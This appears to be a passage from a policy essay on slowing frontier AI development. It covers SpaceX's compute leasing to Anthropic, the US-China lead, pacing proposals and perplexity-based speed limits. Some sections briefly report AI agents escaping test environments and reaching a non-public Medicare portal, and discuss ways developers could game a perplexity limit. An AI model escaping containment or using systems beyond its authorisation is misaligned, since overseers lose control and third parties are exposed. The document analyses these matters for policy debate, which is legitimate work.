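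xAI's full effect on the race depends on what would have happened without it. Its researchers would probably have stayed at Google and other laboratories, or joined OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it made in 2024, so the 100,000 chips in Colossus would have gone to someone else. Some of the money invested in xAI might have gone to its competitors. If so, xAI mostly moved people and chips around, and may even have slowed the leaders by taking researchers and chips they would otherwise have had.

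On the other hand, xAI brought in money that might never have gone into AI otherwise, because many investors were backing Musk personally. It also got chips running sooner than most companies could have, and a rival ended up using many of them.

### A landlord to its competitors

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the deal and higher limits for customers, many of whom could now use its programming tool, Claude Code, twice as much in any five hours. Anthropic badly needed the chips. Demand for its products had taken it by surprise, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

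Earlier that year, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes him explaining that he had since spent time with Anthropic's staff and "no one set off my evil detector". He added that his company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

SpaceX also had a less flattering reason to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing said the deal let it earn money from unused capacity. The deal illustrates the limits of money in this race, because SpaceX owned one of the world's largest supercomputers but found it more useful to a competitor.

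The deal then grew quickly:

| | May 2026 terms | Terms by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything |
| Maximum total | About $42.5 billion or more, through May 2029 | $120.5 billion, into 2029 |

凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports the May figures from SpaceX's filing, and 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports the later ones from Anthropic's filing. Four months of payments at the higher rate would roughly equal everything xAI raised in 2024. The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, some at Colossus 2, where xAI is also training Grok 5.

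Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that Google, like Anthropic, rents capacity from xAI. (A REIT is a company that owns property and earns most of its income from rent.) Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that Reflection AI, another American start-up that builds models, will pay $150 million a month for capacity through 2029. xAI, which had to build its own data centre in 2024, is now renting capacity to a later entrant.

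This is the clearest case of xAI speeding up a rival, though it did so as a supplier rather than as a competitor. Anthropic could serve more customers from the day of the announcement. It might have found the chips elsewhere, but it was short of capacity and nobody else had so many available. xAI could have left the chips partly idle or used them to train Grok, a weaker model. Instead, they support one of the two strongest developers.

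SpaceX also deals with OpenAI, despite Musk's lawsuit. SpaceX bought Cursor, which let programmers choose between models from several companies, including SpaceX's rivals. In August OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI cited a lack of trust and accused X and xAI of breaking earlier contracts.

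Four months later, OpenAI reversed its decision. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and to offer its Astra models to more of the tool's users, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). OpenAI evidently valued those customers more than keeping its models away from Musk.

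SpaceX now gains a great deal if Anthropic does well, because a successful Anthropic can keep paying it rent, whereas in a simple race each company gains only if it finishes first. In the 2013 model, this should lower SpaceX's enmity, much as Microsoft's and Amazon's investments lower theirs. SpaceX forecasts $300–500 billion in revenue from its computing business once it has 10 gigawatts running, so it could do well even if Grok never leads again.

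Lower enmity makes a company less desperate to win, but it doesn't make SpaceX want the developers who rent its chips to slow down, because it earns more when developers need more chips. If several companies agreed to train less, SpaceX could lose rental income as well as its own chance to catch up. The 2013 model doesn't account for a company like this, which cares less about who wins than about how much everyone spends on the race.

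The lease also gives each side some power over the other. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's filing that either company can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. So SpaceX could take back a large share of Anthropic's computing power by the end of May. But it would lose about $37 billion a year in rent and have to find other tenants or put the chips to better use than it did with Colossus 1.

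## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

Competition with China limits how much the United States can slow down alone, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown. If American developers are about eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work before a Chinese developer catches up. To gain more time, they would probably have to make their models harder to copy or persuade China to slow down too.

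### The argument from China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also dismissed the companies' warnings as "a hoax". US House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

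In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead by regulating too much, according to Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

This argument depends on the claims that the lead is small enough to lose in a slowdown and that losing it would do great and perhaps permanent harm. Sacks didn't apply it consistently. In September he told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But if slowing down lets China win, it doesn't matter whether Congress or the companies made the decision. Sacks could reply that other American companies would keep going. His main complaint that weekend, though, was about regulation, which he suspected the leading companies wanted to use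 to hold back newcomers.

Amodei accepts part of the argument that competition with China rules out a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his view that how much democracies can slow down "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that. He fears that these projects would take risks with AI that American companies try to avoid, and that if those risks didn't end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

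In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, so a better model alone doesn't bring military domination. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions both possibilities, but it matters which one worries him more. If the main danger is an AI that nobody controls, building it first in America doesn't make it safer.

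### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of a follower that advances at a steady pace, and slows to a fraction f of that pace. Each month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes f, so the gap closes by 1 − f. The lead therefore lasts L/(1 − f) months. With a lead of eight months:

| Leader's pace, compared with the follower's | How long the lead lasts | Progress the leader makes in that time | Extra time gained |
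|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 months | None | 8 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months' worth | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 24 months' worth | 8 months |

The extra time is always eight months, which is the difference between how long the leader took and how long the same progress would have taken at the follower's pace. A leader that slows down gently spreads those months over a longer period but doesn't get more of them.

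Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but a lead of six to nine months isn't enough to provide it. Gan's main example would require a much longer lead, since the difference between racing and the best common pace was 51 months. A cautious government would also want to end the slowdown before the lead was gone. If it kept three of the eight months in reserve, the leader could go at half speed for 5/0.5 = 10 months instead of 16.

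The formula also assumes that the follower's pace stays the same. If Chinese developers began to automate their own research and doubled their pace while the leader stayed at half its old pace, the gap would close by one and a half months every month. An eight-month lead would then last just over five months.

### If the follower copies the leader

A follower that only copies the leader can never overtake it. If copying each advance takes eight months, the follower stays eight months behind however slowly the leader goes. But the gap in capability shrinks when the leader slows down, because the leader makes less progress in those eight months.

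Real followers both do their own research and copy the leader. Suppose a Chinese developer's own research would move it forward at 40 per cent of the leader's full speed, and it gets the rest of its progress by copying. Copying is easier the further behind it is, because there is more to copy. With the leader at full speed, copying supplies the other 60 per cent and the gap stays at eight months' worth of progress. If the leader slows to 70 per cent, the gap shrinks to four months. There is then half as much to copy, so copying supplies only 30 per cent and both move at the same speed.

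If the leader slows to 50 per cent, the gap settles at about 1.3 months. The follower eventually overtakes only if the leader slows to below 40 per cent. So if the follower copies, the leader can stay at a reduced speed indefinitely without being overtaken, as long as it remains faster than the follower would be on its own.

Copying also weakens the case for going faster. If the American leader in this example sped up to 130 per cent, the gap would grow to 12 months' worth of progress, but copying would eventually bring the Chinese follower up to 130 per cent as well.

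### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put the American lead in capability at six months to a year. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the lead at six to nine months, and thinks it would be about 18 months if Chinese developers weren't distilling American models.

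To distil a model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to produce such answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that American companies suspect thousands of fake accounts were involved. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

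If Chhabra is right, ending distillation would do more to make a slowdown possible than almost anything else the United States could do alone. With an 18-month lead, American developers could advance at half the Chinese pace for three years before China caught up, which would give them about as much extra time as Amodei wants. But the 18-month figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without distillation. It also comes from a company that loses business when rivals copy its models.

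The US lead over China is much larger in compute than in capability. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute lead at about nine to one. China has plenty of electricity, but its main maker of AI chips, Huawei, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. According to an analysis reported by The Decoder, Huawei's total capacity would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and data centres abroad, so they aren't limited to what Huawei can make.

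Parrack thinks this would let the United States slow down. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast once their AI is equally good. It could then slow to just over half its full speed without losing ground. The United States would also have far more chips for using AI in factories, offices and the armed forces. If China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a 17-fold difference.

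Chhabra describes a steady lead, but if research is 1.9 times as fast, the gap should have been growing. Perhaps copying has cancelled out the advantage, or chips are only now becoming so valuable in research, as AI takes over more of the work. Parrack's argument also depends on American export controls, which keep the best chips out of China, and on the laboratories' security. He concedes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model overnight, but adds that pacing would give laboratories time to protect themselves against theft. They would need that protection even if they raced.

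Trump's supporters may also be measuring the wrong lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that China is already ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He fears that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing in this market, since nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. This is a reasonable commercial worry, but it concerns which models the world uses, and a country could lead in that without building the most capable one.

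### Is China trying to win the same race?

Chinese policy documents describe a race for industrial strength more clearly than a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no deadline for building AGI. At a meeting of senior party leaders in April 2025, Xi Jinping asked for AI that was self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications.

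Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the idea of such a race came largely from American rhetoric. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, warned that talk of a race can do harm even when there isn't one, because governments that believe they are racing become less willing to talk to each other and may start a real race.

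Something like this happened before the September 2026 summit. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared falling behind, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless. They would have seen an American offer to slow down as an attempt to protect a shrinking lead. In the 2013 model, each team reacts to the enmity it believes exists, so suspicion alone can make both sides less safe.

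There is also evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. In April 2023 the party's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, although the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". Some of the companies have stated their aims more plainly than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the eventual aim was superintelligence. Berkowitz also notes that no Chinese developers joined the American chief executives in calling for a slowdown.

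Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known American case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He is not reassured by China's present lack of interest, because "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" it could become competitive. He also believes a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. He wants the United States to have a large lead, partly so that it can slow down at the critical moment.

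Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is level with them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the outcome, and points out that Amodei had published a version of the two scenarios in January 2025. If the predicted decisive period keeps getting pushed back, "now or never" is a poor reason to accept extra risk this year. But repeated warnings don't rule out a decisive period, and Amodei believes that AI has recently begun to speed up its own development.

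The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying to build the most advanced AI they can, while the government cares most about using it. A secret national effort to build superintelligence is therefore less likely than American politicians suggest. The American lead still matters, because a company can reach a dangerous capability without its government having planned it. China's pace probably isn't fixed either, since Beijing could direct far more of the country's compute into one project if it became convinced that the Americans were about to gain a permanent advantage.

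### Races that were misjudged

In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. But by the summer of 1942, when the American project was expanding fast, Germany had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb during the war. The Allies became sure of this only in late 1944, after investigators found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project when he heard that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else kept working, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

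The missile gap was a plainer mistake. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range missiles by 1962, or even 1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States was ahead but still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

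In both cases, fear of a rival persisted after the evidence for it was gone. Once a government has committed factories, budgets and careers to a race, it doesn't easily stop when it learns that the rival is far behind.

The comparison fails in an important way, however, because Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles, whereas Chinese companies release very capable models. American researchers can download many of these models and test how far behind they are. The uncertainty in 2026 is about what the Chinese government wants and about unreleased models on either side. Satellites could count missiles and can find large data centres, but they can't detect better training methods.

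Some fears about rivals also turned out to be justified. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the violation. The United States probably lost little, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but the case is a strong reason not to trust an AI agreement without inspections.

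### A trap, or a balance of threats?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and both governments know this, then China has a powerful reason to attack American data centres before the United States finishes. The larger the advantage, the more willing the losing country would be to start a war to prevent defeat. The winner would also have to keep control of an AI it built in a hurry, and the people who command that AI might no longer have to answer to voters.

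Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each would rather hold back if the other did, so an agreement that both could verify would serve them better than a race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same danger but relies on threats to prevent it. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, move on to covert hacking that ruins training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. In this account, no country rushes ahead because each expects its rivals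 to respond this way.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They want the United States to keep competing in chips and ordinary uses of AI, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Their plan therefore allows commercial competition, but not an all-out race to superintelligence.

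The weak point in their plan is that a rival has to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or automating AI research. China might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack on a data centre in Tennessee would also be an attack on the United States, which might retaliate against more than China's computers.

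An agreement has the same weakness, since inspectors would also have to tell dangerous research from ordinary business. But inspectors can go inside and ask questions, which gives them a much better chance than spies. If they make a mistake, the two governments can argue about it before either resorts to bombing.

Both proposals also assume that the two governments believe superintelligence would be decisive. Trump says that robots won't take over the world, and Chinese policy is mostly about industry. If neither government believes superintelligence would be decisive, they are unlikely to go to war over it, but they also have little reason to negotiate limits. That could change quickly. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were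 close to AGI. A longer American lead would then allow more time for safety but also give China more reason to take such steps. A leading country that slowed down openly would use up some of its lead, but would also look less close to winning.

### The hotline of September 2026

The two governments had been talking about AI on and off for more than two years. Brookings calls their May 2024 meeting in Geneva a mismatch because the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Chhabra, then at the White House, co-led the American side. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

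In July 2026 American and Chinese officials were planning new talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model". That is a modest goal, but an agreement to limit frontier models would need such a definition.

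When Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the two statements differ less than their wording suggests.

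Neither statement limits training, defines an incident or provides for inspections. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. In *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi is the more cautious of the two presidents, saying that AI must develop under human control. American advocates of pacing want the same thing, and although the statement is easy to make, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that China would never discuss limits.

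Amodei welcomed the hotline and wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls. These aims are in tension. The controls protect the American lead, which makes a unilateral slowdown possible, but they also give China a grievance and something to demand in return for restraint. Brookings says the two sides still have to settle how the dialogue relates to the controls, among other questions.

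A hotline could prevent a serious misunderstanding between the two governments, though it can't assure either that the other has slowed down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and, by Parrack's account, got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. A phone call from Washington might help, but Beijing might not take it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister.

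## Can rival developers slow down together?

Rival developers agree that they should slow down, but they haven't agreed on how much or on who would check. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all backed a slower pace, and later that month their companies signed a joint promise about safety controls at the White House. The promise doesn't limit how fast anyone trains a model. Since then, Anthropic has announced the clearest delays, which it is making unilaterally.

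To slow down together, rival developers need a way to measure their speed so that they can set a clear limit. They also need a way to check that everyone is keeping to the limit, or each will suspect the others of cheating. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. The companies also need a plan for dealing with any developer that stays out of the agreement and continues at full speed.

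### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared a late-stage race with no time for safety precautions, so in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and to assist that project instead. It left the details to later agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a careful rival. A leader that believed the promise could take full safety precautions, however close behind OpenAI was. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as careful, so a leader has little reason to rely on the promise.

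OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition in its charter. It came closest to merging with one in November 2023, just after its board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that the board asked Amodei to replace him and to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The offer arose from a dispute over who should run OpenAI, and the board didn't say it was acting under the charter.

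The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If three companies each expect to succeed within two years, none of them has much reason to stand aside for another. They need a rule for rivals who are nearly level, which the charter doesn't contain.

### From the July statement to the White House

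The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. That helps if the race is a stag hunt, because developers have less reason to doubt each other when their chief scientists have signed the same statement. But employees can't bind their employers, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

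*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. By 11 September, Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was so short of compute that week that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of chips gains more than usual if its rivals pause too, so Altman's interest in a joint pause isn't clear evidence of caution.

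The next day Amodei published his plan, which has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access to its staff, systems and training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as they can verify them.

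He ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

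Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

Altman went furthest on the first step, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too. But according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that he had in mind safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Companies can adopt all three and still train models as fast as before. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI proposed common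 measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, and wanted the United States to lead the work.

Within a day, Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, partly because of China. Sixteen days later he brought the companies to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which sells chips to the other companies.

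They promised four layers of control for frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they are aligned, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

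The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties. None of these terms concerns the pace of development, so a company could comply with all of them and still speed up.

Still, the accord committed Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies had weaker records on safety reporting than Anthropic's, to outside audits and board oversight. Rivals could also use the regular meetings to negotiate limits. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

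Altman has also taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry has discussed, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports. The newsletter doubted that OpenAI could easily pace its own technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree.

### What would a speed limit measure?

Developers could set a minimum wait between steps, or cap how much compute they use or how capable their models become. Each of these limits is hard to define exactly.

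Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, relies partly on waiting. He proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
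| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, modelled on bank supervisors |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait before a company uses a significantly better model to help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a company may cross only if its safety and security have kept up |

He suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a significantly better model every 90 days, a 60-day wait would let it use each model to build better ones for only the last 30 days before the next arrived. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would always be working with the previous model. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, would let them use each new model for 76 of the 90 days.

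Whether a model is "significantly better" is harder to check than how much time has passed. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them triggered the waiting period. To prevent this, the law would have to count the small gains together.

Compute used for capabilities work is hard to identify because companies also use chips to serve customers and study safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to distinguish the work that makes AI more capable. Their definition must be simple enough for experts to agree on and still work if companies relabel their projects, and cutting the work it covers must slow progress. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a harmful one.

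The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies could then no longer use their remaining compute to improve safety. Making the rule easier to enforce therefore leaves less room for the research a slowdown is meant to allow.

OpenAI wants to limit capability itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They would loosen the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

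The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, but somebody has to decide when a movable limit moves, and if each developer decides for itself, each will be under pressure to move the limit whenever a rival gets close.

### Perplexity

OpenAI has perplexity in mind as the measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed it as a shared yardstick about a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

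Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Take a passage the model has never seen and note the probability, p, that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^loss.

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model gives the correct pieces higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. A speed limit would therefore forbid perplexity below a certain level until developers had got better at understanding and monitoring AI.

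This measure has advantages. It is calculated rather than based on a company's opinion about its own safety, and it has kept tracking progress while many other tests became too easy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied improvements in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which companies rarely do.

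Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it by trial and reward. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for some older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability scale and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

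Kaplan also thinks a developer could evade the limit with almost no effort, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. This would be much easier than cheating on ordinary tests, which requires making a model look better than it is.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite.

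An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 4 assigns a probability of one in a million to one in every hundred pieces of text, and predicts the rest as well as before. Its average loss is then 0.99 × ln 4 + 0.01 × ln 1,000,000, or about 1.51. That gives a perplexity of about 4.5, so it would look like a weaker model.

A developer could even raise a model's perplexity without changing its predictions. If a model gives two consecutive pieces of text a probability of 1/4 each, it gives the pair a probability of 1/16. Treating the pair as one piece raises the perplexity from 4 to 16. Auditors can correct for this by measuring the loss per character, but Larsen and colleagues warn that what counts as cheating may not always be clear. A company might have good technical reasons to change how it divides up text or what it trains a model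 to predict.

Finally, Kaplan objects that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that pursues the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of the simulated tasks that developers use for this training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. So a badly chosen speed limit could make AI more dangerous without slowing its development much.

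Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could amend it once it existed. This seems right, but the limit could do harm if governments and companies mistook it for a complete solution and stopped looking for other controls.

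Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own figures for how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Several measures are harder to cheat on than one, but they also give companies more to argue about. No company is a neutral judge, because a limit on pretraining first constrains the company with the best pretrained model.

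### Who would check?

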